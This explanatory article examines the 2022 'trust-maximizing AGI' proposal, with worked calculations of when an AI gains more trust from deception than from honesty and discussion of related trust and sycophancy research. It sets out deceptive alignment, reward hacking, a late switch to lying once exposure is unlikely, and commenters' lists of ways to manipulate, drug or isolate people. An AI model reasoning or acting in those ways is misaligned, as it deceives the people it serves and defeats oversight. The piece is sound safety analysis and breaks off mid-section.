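# Trust-Maximizing AGI: Human Trust as the Goal of an AI

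## The 2022 proposal and the goal it states

A trust-maximizer is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose final goal is to get as much trust from human adults as it can. An AGI is a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, possibly much better. Karl von Wendt and Jan Kirchner described the trust-maximizer in a 2022 essay on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the informal debate about AI risk. They asked whether such a machine would treat people honestly, given that lies tend to come out and liars tend to lose trust. They thought that under some conditions it would.

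Von Wendt is a German writer who publishes science fiction and children's books as Karl Olsberg and blogs about the risks of AI. The literature festival biography ilb's *Karl Olsberg* mentions a doctorate on expert systems and artificial intelligence, several start-ups, and techno-thrillers about data networks and self-learning programs. Kirchner posts on the forum as Jan and was then a doctoral student in computational neuroscience at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, according to the forum profile. Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner* says Kirchner has since moved to the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).

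The two developed the idea in the AI Safety Camp. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp edition 8* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Uustalu, 2023) describes the camp as a programme that brings together new collaborators from around the world, who agree on a research proposal and then try safety research in intensive sprints. The trust-maximizer essay seems to reflect that setting. It is exploratory, and the two deliberately left several of its questions open.

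### Why deception is the starting point

Von Wendt and Kirchner had in mind an AGI with a goal function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. The AGI picks the actions it expects to lead to the highest score. Its final goal is whatever the function rewards for its own sake, and its instrumental goals are those it pursues only because they help achieve the final one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that very different final goals lead to much the same instrumental goals. Almost any goal therefore gives an AGI a reason to seek power. For example, a machine with the goal of curing malaria and one with the goal of making paperclips can both use more money and computers, and neither can achieve its goal if somebody switches it off.

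People will usually want to limit that power. The machine could respond with persuasion, bribery, bullying or deception, and von Wendt and Kirchner expected deception would often be the easiest. People are fairly easy to fool and are the weakest link in most secure systems, so the machine could trick someone into revealing a password instead of breaking the encryption.

They also pointed to deceptive alignment, which can arise during training. The system has picked up a goal its developers did not intend, but it behaves as if it shared theirs because that gets it through training with its own goal intact. A related failure is reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measured goal without achieving what its designers wanted to measure. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera shows no dirt can cover the camera instead of cleaning.

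In 2022 much of this was a forecast. Since then, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* has reported on a study in which language models lied in response to straightforward questions when the prompt gave them an incentive to. Telling the models to always be honest helped slightly, and modifying their internal representations helped moderately, but neither stopped the lying. Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *The Deception Problem* describes a workshop where people from AI labs, government institutes and universities tried to work out what solutions would require.

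Von Wendt and Kirchner looked for a final goal for which deception would be a poor strategy, rather than trying to stop the AI from seeking power or to catch it when it lies.

### The goal, phrase by phrase

The 2022 proposal states a goal for an AI that might run the world: "maximize the total expected trust in it by human adults". Nearly every word of that goal reflects a choice.

The "total" is trust added up over people and over time, or the area under a curve of humanity's trust in the machine. In the comments, one reader took trust to be a level, something like an average review score, and worried that the machine could push the score up quickly and then kill everyone before they could revise it. The authors answered that the area under the curve stops growing once everyone is dead, assuming that the dead do not count as trusting anybody, so the machine would have reason to keep humanity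 alive and even increase the number of humans.

Maximizing total trust can lead to a different choice than maximizing average trust. Suppose each adult's trust in a given year lies between 0 and 1. Ten adults who trust the machine at 0.5 for ten years contribute 50 units, while five adults who trust it at 0.9 for ten years contribute 45. A machine that maximizes the total would favor the larger group, even though the smaller group's average trust is much higher.

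"Expected" means that the machine weighs each possible outcome by its probability. A plan with even odds of gaining 1,000 units of trust or none is worth 500, so the machine prefers it to a plan that yields 450 for certain. It would risk all the trust it has on a coin toss if the average result were slightly higher than what it could get safely. The probabilities are the machine's own estimates, so if it overrates its skill at lying, it will lie more than would actually maximize expected trust.

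The word "discounted" does not appear in the goal itself, but the authors brought it in when they explained how the machine should add up trust over time. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which the machine multiplies trust for each period that it lies in the future. Written out, the machine maximizes

V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ Tᵢ(t) ]

where Tᵢ(t) is the trust of person i in period t, γ is the discount factor, and E stands for the expected value. If trust holds steady forever and γ is 0.9 per year, the first ten years make up about 65% of the total. With γ at 0.99 they make up less than 10%. And with no discounting at all (γ equal to 1), steady trust that lasts forever adds up to infinity, which leaves the machine unable to rank two plans that both achieve it.

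The choice of factor matters a great deal. A low factor gives the machine an incentive to gain trust quickly by deceiving people, while a high one could lead it to sacrifice the freedom of people now alive for the trust of future generations. The proposal calls for a balance between the two and says it would be difficult to strike, but does not suggest a number.

The essay leaves the definition of "trust" open. In the comments, the authors said they meant the fuzzy human concept, which has an emotional side as well as a rational one, such as a child's trust in her mother or a driver's trust that other cars will follow the traffic rules. They distinguished this from the mere reliability of a light switch.

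Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) give a more precise account of trust in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They begin with a common definition of trust between people. To trust someone is to believe that they will look after your interests, and to let yourself depend on what they do even though it could hurt you. They argue that trust therefore requires risk. A loan officer can trust an AI's credit scores only if a wrong score would do harm and the officer knows that one is possible. An AI built to maximize trust in this sense would have some reason to keep people depending on it for things that matter, because nobody could trust a machine whose actions could never harm anyone.

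Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trusting an AI always means trusting it to keep to a particular contract, and that any discussion of such trust must state the contract explicitly. The 2022 goal does not include one. Someone might trust the machine's medical advice completely and its political advice not at all, and the goal does not specify how to combine those two attitudes into one number.

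The phrase "by human adults" limits whose trust counts. It excludes other AIs, and it excludes children except as future adults, which is a little strange given the example of the child and her mother. The definition was meant to be narrower still, counting only clear-minded adults who can make informed decisions, free of drugs and psychological pressure. The word "human" also needs care. One commenter granted only as an assumption that the machine would have an understanding of "human" that it could not game.

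### Trust in what, exactly?

The words "in it" are among the hardest parts of the goal to define. An AGI could be a loose network of systems, each with its own reward function, rather than one machine in one place. It might also copy itself to work faster or to make itself harder to destroy. It is then unclear whether trust earned by a copy on another continent counts for the original, and which of them loses trust if a copy cheats someone.

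Von Wendt and Kirchner suggested attaching the trust to a brand, "like Google", instead of to a particular machine. Companies already use brands this way, and customers pay noticeably more for the same product when it carries a name they trust. An AGI with this goal would protect its brand carefully. It could put the name on every interface it controls and every book it writes, and license it to other AIs that meet its standards of honesty.

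The 2022 proposal notes that the machine could buy products people already trust and put its own brand on them, gaining trust it had not earned. The proposal says that the definition of "it" must prevent this, but does not attempt to give one.

There is a loophole in the other direction too, because the AGI can act without its brand. Suppose it runs a friendly medical service under the brand and an unbranded fraud operation. As long as nobody connects the two, the fraud does not reduce trust in the brand. Tying trust to the machine and all its copies would close this gap in principle, since the victims' distrust would then count against the right party, but only if they found out who had cheated them. It would also bring back the question of what counts as a copy, whereas a brand is easy to recognize.

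### Trust as an end

People often use deception to gain trust, so a machine that seeks trust might not be honest. "Trust-Maximizing AGI" answers this objection with its central idea, that people who deceive usually need trust only for a while, as a means to something else. A politician needs it until the election or the end of a term, and a scammer needs it for even less time. When the truth comes out they lose the trust, but by then they have the office or the money.

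A trust-maximizer seeks trust for its own sake, not as a means to office or money. Betraying people therefore helps it only if the betrayal creates more trust than it destroys. Von Wendt and Kirchner cautiously concluded that the usual advantage of deception might change when trust is the final goal.

Patience may account for some of the trustworthy behavior expected of an AI whose final goal is trust. In *Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce*, Hazard and Singh proved that, under fairly general assumptions, a rational agent's discount factor, which reflects its patience, is a direct measure of its trustworthiness. Their agents are traders who want ordinary gains, not trust for its own sake. Similarly, a shopkeeper who expects to be in business for thirty years has a good reason to be honest this year, whatever the shopkeeper's final goal.

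What the final goal adds, I think it is fair to say, is the removal of one kind of exit.

A patient shopkeeper can still cheat the last customers before retiring, and a patient AGI with some other goal can betray people once it no longer needs their trust. A trust-maximizer always needs trust, but if it has a low discount factor, it will behave much like a scammer, because trust lost next year hardly counts. The proposal's contrast between trust as a means and trust as an end therefore holds only if the AGI is also patient.

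A commenter asked what advantage a trust-maximizer had over a utility maximizer, an agent that maximizes some numerical measure of how good outcomes are. The authors replied that trust could serve as a signal of utility, because people trust someone when they think that person benefits them and respects their values. Designers would then not have to write down what human values are, which nobody knows how to do, because an honest trust-maximizer would find out what they are and try to respect them. The authors added that deception might be less attractive to such a machine, but conceded that a trust-maximizer is probably just a special kind of utility maximizer.

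The word "honest" matters in that reply because a deceptive trust-maximizer would study human values just as carefully, to tell people what they want to hear. The signal also indicates benefit only while people can judge whether the machine is benefiting them. So under the proposal, designers don't have to list human values, but they have to define trust, which may not be much easier.

### Trust and warranted trust

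The stated goal is trust, with no requirement that the trust be warranted. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) treats trust as a person's attitude towards a system, and trustworthiness as a property of the system that justifies that attitude. Users may not trust a trustworthy system, or may place a lot of trust in a less trustworthy one, since trust also depends on things like their expertise and personality.

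*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines warranted trust as trust that the AI's trustworthiness causes, and notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted. For example, if an AI gives good advice nine times out of ten, a user might trust it to just that degree because it has a pleasant voice. The amount of trust would be right, but it would not be warranted, because the user would go on trusting the AI if its advice got worse and its voice stayed the same.

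*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) uses "warranted" a little differently, to mean that the level of trust matches the system's trustworthiness. It stresses that trust needs justification and should not exist for its own sake, which is close to the opposite of making trust a final goal. When trust exceeds trustworthiness, people rely on the system too much and should trust it less. A trust-maximizer would count the excess as a gain, and would aim for complete trust even if its advice were right only 80% of the time.

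When a commenter objected that any measure of trust can be gamed, the authors replied that trust as a goal works directly against reward hacking, because hacking would undermine "justified" long-term trust. That would be a good answer if the goal were to maximize justified trust, but the stated goal omits the word "justified". With the goal as written, a hack that nobody ever discovers would not undermine the trust the machine is maximizing. Adding the word would repair the argument, but someone would then have to specify, in a form a machine can optimize, when trust has the right cause.

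Von Wendt and Kirchner acknowledged gaps like this one. They wrote that they were not proposing that the trust-maximizer would be safe, and in the comments they called the essay far from a feasible solution to the alignment problem. A commenter complained that they had assumed away the interesting part, a definition of trust that resists gaming. They agreed that they had left out the "hard part" because they had no solution for it. They hoped the idea might be useful in combination with others.

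The 2022 proposal also considers a stricter goal, to "maximize the total expected trust in it while always being honest". Given a workable definition of "honest", this would force the machine to be honest. But the proposal aims to show that, under certain conditions, honesty could be the best strategy even without such a rule. It acknowledges that these conditions are not entirely clear.

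## When honesty earns more trust than deception

Von Wendt and Kirchner compare trust to a tree that takes years to grow and minutes to fell. They argue that a single discovered lie can destroy it, and that people will eventually expect an AI to deliver on its false promises. An AI can, however, stay honest indefinitely. They conclude that an honest strategy works better the longer the AI keeps to it, while trust won by deception becomes less stable over time.

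An honest strategy here means gaining trust only through true statements and kept promises, without manipulation. A deceptive strategy uses lies, false promises or manipulation whenever they gain more trust, so a deceptive machine may still tell the truth most of the time.

*Trust-Maximizing AGI* also argues that honesty helps the machine cooperate with people, institutions and other AIs, since it is hard to fool all of them at once. Kuipers explains in *Trust and Cooperation* that people cooperate voluntarily only if they trust their partners not to exploit them by doing less than their share or taking more. Kuipers warns that an agent whose measure of success ignores trust will exploit its partners deliberately and leave them less willing to cooperate next time. A trust-maximizer does care about people's trust in it, but it would value the trust of other AIs, or trust between people, only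 as a means to that.

According to the 2022 essay, whether honesty or deception earns more trust depends on several factors. One is how much people initially trust a stranger, which varies with their personality, culture and experience. Others are how fast honesty builds trust and how high that trust can rise, a limit the essay concedes could be lower than what deception can reach in the short term. Deception risks exposure, after which trust drops sharply, though liars sometimes regain part of it. Rivals can hurt an honest AI with false accusations. The outcome also depends on the discount factor, which sets how much later trust counts. The essay does not estimate values for any of these factors.

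### A worked example

The following illustrative calculation uses invented numbers and is not part of the 2022 proposal. Trust here is an average over a fixed population, from 0 to 1, and d is the discount factor.

Honest trust starts at h and climbs towards a ceiling H. In period t it equals

H − (H − h)gᵗ

where g is the share of the remaining gap that is still there one period later. With h = 0.3, H = 0.8 and g = 0.8, trust goes from 0.3 to 0.4, then 0.48, and so on. Adding up all periods, with discounting, gives

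honest total = H/(1 − d) − (H − h)/(1 − dg)

The first term is what the machine would get if people's trust were at its ceiling from the first day, and the second is what it loses because trust builds slowly.

Deceptive trust jumps straight to D = 0.9. In each period there is a chance p, the exposure chance, that people find out. From the next period on, trust then stays at R = 0.1 for good. If V is the value of a deception that nobody has discovered yet, then

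V = D + d[(1 − p)V + pR/(1 − d)]

because the machine collects D now and next period either still has its secret or has lost it. Solving for V gives

deceptive total = [D + dpR/(1 − d)] / [1 − d(1 − p)]

| Discount factor | Exposure chance per period | Honest total | Deceptive total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5% | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 13.9 | 10.2 |
| 0.95 | 1% | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 77.6 | 50.2 |
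| 0.99 | 0.1% | 77.6 | 82.8 |

If a deception has a 5% chance of being exposed each period, it lasts twenty periods on average. A machine with a discount factor of 0.8 gives trust twenty periods away about 1% of the weight of trust today, so losing that trust has little effect on its choice. At 0.95 the weight is about 36%, and honesty is clearly the better strategy. Honesty and deception break even at a discount factor of roughly 0.91.

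But even a patient AI gains more trust overall by deceiving if exposure is unlikely enough. At a discount factor of 0.95, deception gives more trust overall once the chance of exposure falls below about 1.8% per period. At 0.99, the threshold is about 0.19%. If nobody could discover the deception, it would be the better choice at any discount factor with these numbers, because it gives more trust in every period.

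A deceptive machine dealing with billions of people would have to maintain many lies, which favors honesty. Suppose each lie has a one in a thousand chance of being exposed per period, independently of the others, and that one exposure ruins everything. Fifty such lies together carry about a 4.9% risk of exposure per period. At a discount factor of 0.95, nineteen lies are enough to make honesty the better strategy.

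False accusations reduce honesty's advantage but do not eliminate it. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance in each period of permanently ruining the machine's reputation, regardless of what the machine has done. The honest total at 0.95 falls from 13.9 to 10.2. A deceptive machine faces this risk in addition to its 5% chance of exposure, and its total falls to 8.9.

### Switching to deception later

Von Wendt and Kirchner worried that a very powerful system might lie so well that people could never catch it, much as a dog cannot understand its master's tricks. They added that the system would probably have to be honest for some time before it became that powerful, and that it is unclear what might then motivate it to start lying.

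In the worked example, the motive is simply the remaining gap between 0.8 and 0.9. Suppose honest trust has reached its ceiling of 0.8. Staying honest forever is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.95), or 16. Switching pays if

p < (1 − d)(D − H) / [d(H − R)]

which comes to about 0.75% per period. The machine gains 0.1 in each period that the deception lasts, and exposure would cost it 0.7 in every period afterwards.

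This partly supports the paper's remark. A machine just starting out would choose deception at any exposure chance below 1.8%, while one with an established honest reputation would do so only if the chance were less than half that, because it has more to lose and no longer faces a slow start. Still, a more capable AI is presumably harder to catch. If the exposure chance starts at 5% and halves with every upgrade, it falls to about 0.6% after three upgrades, and the established machine switches to deception. Its goal is the same as before, and people could not have predicted the switch from its honest record.

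In the comments, von Wendt accepted that the machine may have an incentive to switch to deception if it becomes more effective than honesty. He thought a beneficial trust-maximizer would need some self-regulation to keep it from deceiving people for a marginal gain in measured trust, and noted that humans usually know when they have enough. Such self-regulation would help, but it would have to be added to the design, because a plain maximizer keeps seeking more trust no matter how much it has.

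The switch would also lose its appeal if honesty could reach the same trust ceiling as deception. "Trust-Maximizing AGI" expresses the hope that an honest machine might bring its ceiling close to 100% by reducing conflict, improving education and fighting disinformation. With H and D both at 0.9, an established honest machine has nothing to gain by lying. A new machine still might, because deception would let it avoid the slow start, but only if the chance of exposure were below about 1%. Much therefore depends on whether people would ever trust a truthful machine as much as a flattering one.

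*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) modelled a similar problem in economics, in which someone must decide whether to trust an adviser with unknown motives. The adviser can show reliability only through actions, and becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. A hostile adviser therefore has good reason to act like a friend, build up a record of truth, and then sacrifice that credibility by telling one lie when it would gain the most from it.

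Sobel's hostile adviser sacrifices its credibility to get something else, which a trust-maximizer has no reason to do. But a trust-maximizer could give up a secure trust level of 0.8 for a slightly risky 0.9. Like the person in Sobel's model, the people watching couldn't use its record to tell whether it was honest or a patient deceiver until the deception began.

### How trust recovers after a lie

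The worked example assumes that trust grows slowly and collapses when a lie comes out. Research on people supports the first half fairly well. In a study of nuclear energy, the psychologist Paul Slovic found that bad events changed people's reported trust much more than good events did, and concluded that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that keep destroying trust. This is a little awkward for the hope in *Trust-Maximizing AGI* that an honest machine would raise trust by strengthening democratic institutions.

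*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found the same asymmetry in a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food. But in two surveys on the nuclear industry and the food supply, *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that initial trust mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. An established reputation may therefore reduce the effect of some bad news, which would protect an honest machine from false accusations but also a dishonest one from true ones. The asymmetry also applies to bad news that doesn't involve lying, so an honest machine could lose trust quickly over an honest mistake.

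*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) separated the effect of lying from the effect of merely behaving badly. Its 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game with what they thought was another player. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner, which tripled it to $18. The partner then decided how much to give back. The partner was part of the experiment, and returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round. Half of the participants also got notes from the partner before the first two rounds, falsely promising to return $12.

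The lies worked at first. The reported earnings imply that, among participants who got no later messages, those who received the false promises passed the money about 72% of the time in the first two rounds, against 46% for the others. The effect then reversed, even though the partner behaved equally well towards both groups from round three on. Using a model fitted to the data, Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that in the long run the deceived participants passed the money about 52% of the time, against 89% for those whom the partner had cheated without lying to them.

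Lying also made later promises less effective. After the partner promised in writing to return $9 from then on, passing in the next round rose by 58 percentage points among participants who had only been cheated, but by about 7 points among those who had also been deceived. An apology without a promise had no significant effect in either group.

The partner's notional earnings show the same trade-off as the worked example. Averaged over all the later messages, a lying partner would have made $12.10 per round in the first two rounds, and a silent cheat $8.53. In rounds three to six, the liar would have made $3.95 per round and the silent cheat $6.48. Over all six rounds, the liar would have made about $40 and the silent cheat about $43.

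Schweitzer and colleagues concluded that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. That is a strong claim to base on an experiment with five rounds of good behavior, and the long-run difference of 37 percentage points has a standard error of 17. The researchers acknowledge that the design also made recovery too easy in one respect, because participants saw the partner's good behavior even in rounds when they kept their money. Outside the laboratory, many people who discover a lie leave and never see the liar reform.

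Even so, 52% is much higher than the 0.1 in the worked example. Treating a passing rate as a level of trust is crude, but if R is 0.52, deception with a 5% chance of exposure and a discount factor of 0.95 is worth 14.3, slightly more than honesty's 13.9. Deception is worth more than honesty once R exceeds about 0.48. The paper's argument therefore holds only if liars lose most of their trust for good, and a partial, lasting loss like the one in this experiment may not be enough.

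The participants also seem to have anticipated something like Sobel's hostile adviser. The experimenters told them in advance which round would be the last, and passing dropped significantly in that round, even though the partner had returned $9 four times in a row.

### Leaders whose followers forgive them

One commenter thought the 2022 essay "Trust-Maximizing AGI" badly overestimated the consequences of a lie coming out. In the commenter's experience, people who discover that their favorite leader lied usually carry on as before. The commenter gave the example of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, who said in a 2013 campaign that migrants committed half of the crimes in Moscow, when official statistics put the share at a quarter. According to the commenter, many liberal Russians recognized this as a lie and kept supporting him. The commenter argued that once people decide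 someone is on their side, they will often ignore all evidence to the contrary.

Von Wendt replied that people can trust a leader in two ways. They can believe what the leader says, and they can believe that the leader is right for them and serves their interests. He thought that even Vladimir Putin's most loyal followers know that Putin often lies. Followers who stop believing a leader's words can still trust the leader to serve their interests, and would feel betrayed only if the leader acted against them. Von Wendt said that an honest trust-maximizer would have to earn both kinds of trust, even from groups with conflicting interests.

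Experiments on fact-checking fit this distinction quite well. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested corrections of two claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 US presidential campaign. The first experiment used samples of 1,203 and 2,983 people. Some participants read an article about Trump's claims that crime was rising, and others read the same article with FBI figures showing a long decline. In the smaller sample, Trump supporters' average belief that crime had gone up fell from 4.17 to 3.31 on a five-point scale. Their opinion of Trump, also measured on a five-point scale, fell by 0.10 points in one sample and 0.21 in the other, but neither change was statistically significant.

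The second experiment took place on the night of a presidential debate, in case the first had come too late to change anyone's mind about the candidate. A correction again made Trump supporters' beliefs more accurate, this time about unemployment in Michigan and Ohio. Five days later they were somewhat less likely to think that Trump had won the debate, but their plans to vote for Trump had not changed.

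However, Trump supporters rated the article as less fair when it included the fact-check, and in the smaller sample they also rated federal crime statistics as less accurate. A truthful AI would often have to correct people in the same way. It could convince them of an unwelcome fact and still lose some of their trust for saying it, which would limit how much trust honesty can earn.

One false claim may be too little evidence to change anyone's view of a politician. *Does truth matter to voters?* (Aird, Ecker and colleagues, 2018) tested this by showing 370 Australians fact-checks of statements by the leader of one of the two main parties. Half saw four false and four true statements, and the other half saw four false and one true. Support did not change significantly in the balanced group. In the mostly false group it fell, whether or not the leader came from the participant's preferred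 side, and average feelings towards the leader dropped from 0.48 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar* (Swire‐Thompson, Ecker and colleagues, 2019) made the same comparison in the United States. Feelings towards politicians again fell only when false statements clearly outnumbered true ones, and the effect was extremely small. Aird and colleagues give a drop from 0.45 to 0.43 for an American study with statements by Trump and Bernie Sanders. They suggest that the difference may have to do with American politics being more polarized.

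These experiments don't settle the argument between von Wendt and the commenter. They measured participants' feelings and voting plans right after the fact-checks or a few days later, not whether participants thought the politician served their interests. The false statements also did participants no direct harm, whereas the lie in the trust game cost participants money and did lasting damage to their trust. People may well forgive lies told on their behalf more easily than lies told at their expense, as von Wendt's reply roughly implies.

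The balanced group's results are evidence against the claim that a single lie can destroy trust. Those participants learned that half of the statements they had read were false, yet their support barely changed. A deceptive machine could exploit this by surrounding its lies with plenty of accurate, useful information, so that being caught occasionally does little harm to trust.

How much exposure reduces trust also depends on which of von Wendt's two kinds of trust the goal counts. If it counts something like the warmth that voters feel for a politician, and exposure reduces that by about a fifth, as in the Australian study, then R is about 0.73. Deception then earns more trust than honesty, 15.3 to 13.9, even if the chance of exposure is 20% per period. If the goal counts belief in what the machine says, R could be far lower, and the argument in "Trust-Maximizing AGI" is much more likely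 to hold.

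## Defining and measuring trust so that it cannot be faked

The worked example treated trust as a number between 0 and 1. Designers of a real trust-maximizer would have to measure people's trust to get that number, and the machine would maximize the number whether or not people's actual trust rose with it. Von Wendt and Kirchner discussed several of the choices a designer would face, but did not try to solve this problem.

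### What to count as trust

Psychologists distinguish cognitive trust, which rests on reasons to expect a certain behavior, from affective trust, which rests on feelings, such as the sense that someone cares about you. A patient might trust a surgeon because few of the surgeon's operations go wrong, or because the surgeon was kind. If the goal includes only cognitive trust, the machine gains nothing by being charming but can still fake a good track record, whereas if it includes only affective trust, the machine just needs to be charming. Von Wendt wanted to count both, which means that the machine can use either method and that someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of trust.

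The simplest way to measure trust is a survey. Surveys can pick up what behavior hides, such as resentment towards a machine people have no choice but to use. However, the machine could bribe or force people to say they trust it, which the 2022 proposal compares to elections in autocratic regimes. Secret ballots and independent pollsters would help against that, but not against sincere trust that has the wrong cause. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate. They also argue that asking people whether they trust an AI with a trivial task doesn't measure trust, because they have nothing to lose.

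The proposal's other trust indicators come from behavior, such as how often people use the machine and whether they follow its advice. These are harder to fake, since people lose something when they act on bad advice. But the machine can increase its use by getting rid of the alternatives, and it can raise compliance by recommending what people were going to do anyway, such as eating lunch around noon.

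One commenter pointed out a problem with percentage indicators. If everyone died, nobody would decline to follow the machine's recommendations, and the share of people following them would be zero divided by zero. The score would then depend on how the programmer chose to handle that case. Counting followers instead would fix this and would also fit the word "total" in the goal.

The proposal suggests using several indicators of trust at once to make reward hacking harder. For example, people who take a bribe to praise the machine in a survey may still ignore its advice. How much this helps depends on whether a single trick can raise all the indicators together.

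As another commenter objected, any imperfect indicator of trust stops tracking real trust at its extremes, and a maximizer seeks out those extremes. Suppose each plan's score is the real trust it would earn plus an error, and that both follow a bell curve with the same spread. On average, only half of the top plan's lead over a typical plan is real trust. Averaging four indicators with unrelated errors raises that share to 80%. But if the same tricks raise all four, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the share is only about 54%. And if tricks can raise the score much further than real trust can, almost all of the lead will come from tricks.

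### Counting only clear-minded adults

The authors wanted to count only clear-minded adults when measuring trust, and a commenter's list of ways the machine might manipulate people shows why. It could genetically engineer people to be more trusting, or give them oxytocin or drugs that make them suggestible. If people uncovered its lies, it could damage their brains to erase the memory, and it could isolate those who still doubted it from the rest of society. The authors agreed that there are "a thousand ways" to manipulate people into trusting an AGI, but replied that all of this would be dishonest and that a definition of trust could try to exclude force, drugs, amnesia and hypnosis.

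Such a definition would stop the machine from earning trust by drugging people, but the machine could still gain by drugging its critics if distrust counts as a negative score. If trust runs from 0 to 1, a person with no trust in the machine adds nothing to the total, so excluding that person by drugging them would not raise it. But Jacovi and colleagues point out that distrust is more than a lack of trust, because it involves a belief that the AI may act against your interests. A designer might therefore score distrust as negative, say −0.5. Drugging a distrustful person would then raise the total by 0.5, because that person would no longer be counted.

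Isolating doubters gets around the rule more easily. The doubters remain clear-minded, and so do the people who no longer hear from them.

### Whether honesty prevents gaming

Another commenter argued that the machine would switch strategies as soon as it could confidently game its designers' chosen measure. Von Wendt replied, in part, that an honest strategy "simply forbids any kind of reward hacking".

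The goal of maximizing trust does not itself commit a machine to honesty. The case for the trust-maximizer is that it will choose honesty because honesty earns the most trust. But if the measure of trust can be gamed, the machine will choose whatever earns the highest score, which may be gaming. The argument is therefore circular, because it relies on the measure to make the machine honest and on the machine's honesty to protect the measure. Something else has to protect the measure first, such as a high enough chance that people will discover the gaming and that the score will then fall.

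One commenter suggested replacing trust with a more specific goal, making correct predictions, which they thought would be much harder to game. An AGI that consistently predicted the stock market correctly, for example, would gain credibility. Von Wendt replied that the proposal's idea of trust was broader than reliability. An advantage of the commenter's goal is that predictions can be checked against market results rather than people's opinions. But a powerful AI could move the market to make its predictions come true, and a perfect forecaster may still not care what happens to people.

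Von Wendt accepted that the design needs independent criteria for measuring trust, and named three further conditions for a beneficial trust-maximizer. It would need a clear definition of trust that rules out "fake trust", such as trust gained by drugging people; a reward function that combines the different kinds of trust reasonably, which he called easier said than done; and the self-regulation discussed earlier. These conditions fairly describe what the 2022 proposal lacks.

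### When agreement looks like accuracy

Even if a designer managed to exclude drugs, bribes and threats, clear-minded people could still give the machine a reason to mislead them. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro explained why in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). When people can't check a report directly, they judge its source partly by whether the report fits what they already believe. This is rational, because an accurate source is more likely to say things that are probably true. But it means a source can build a reputation for accuracy by slanting its reports towards its audience's beliefs.

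Some invented numbers make this clearer. A reader is 80% sure that a new tax will cost jobs. The reader thinks that a newspaper is equally likely to be careful, and always right, or careless, and no better than a coin toss. If the paper reports that the tax will cost jobs, the probability that it is careful rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 62%

If it reports the opposite, the probability falls to 29%. So a careful paper that finds that the tax won't eliminate jobs damages its reputation for care by reporting this.

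The paper's incentives change if readers may later learn the truth. If they do, the honest paper's reputation rises to 67%, and the reputation of a paper that told readers what they expected falls to zero. With these numbers, honesty gives the better expected reputation if the chance of the truth coming out is more than about one in three. This calculation assumes that readers don't suspect slant. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model they do, and the bias still arises. The bias is smaller when readers get independent evidence about what happened, and competition between separately owned outlets can also reduce it.

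A trust-maximizer would be in the same position as the newspaper. It could be honest about tomorrow's weather with little risk of losing trust, but honesty would be riskier about the long-run effects of a policy or about who was right in a quarrel. Showing its reasoning might not help much. According to Jacovi and colleagues, people come to trust an AI's visible reasoning when it matches how they think such reasoning should go.

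In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. They first measured how common it is, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

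They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. For half of them, the chatbot treated their behavior as justified, and for the other half, as unjustified. Participants with the flattering chatbot rated its competence and reliability 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologize or make amends.

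The integrity score included ratings of how truthful and genuine the chatbot was. In a 2025 preprint of the same research, Cheng and colleagues also report that participants described the flattering chatbot in terms such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. Flattery thus raised cognitive trust, moral trust and the intention to come back. This is a problem for a designer who hopes to check each indicator against the others.

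Another of the experiments gives a reason not to rely on surveys alone. Participants read advice from an AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, yet the flattery influenced their judgment just as much.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to honest advice, because the critical chatbot always disapproved of what the participant had done. An honest adviser would sometimes agree, and might earn more trust than one that always disapproves. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Participants also gave their ratings right after one conversation, before they could lose a friend by following the advice.

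Designing an AI to earn affective trust may make it less accurate, even if its designers never ask for flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as how much its answers lead users to think it has good intentions, which signals trustworthiness and friendliness. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They then tested the models on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

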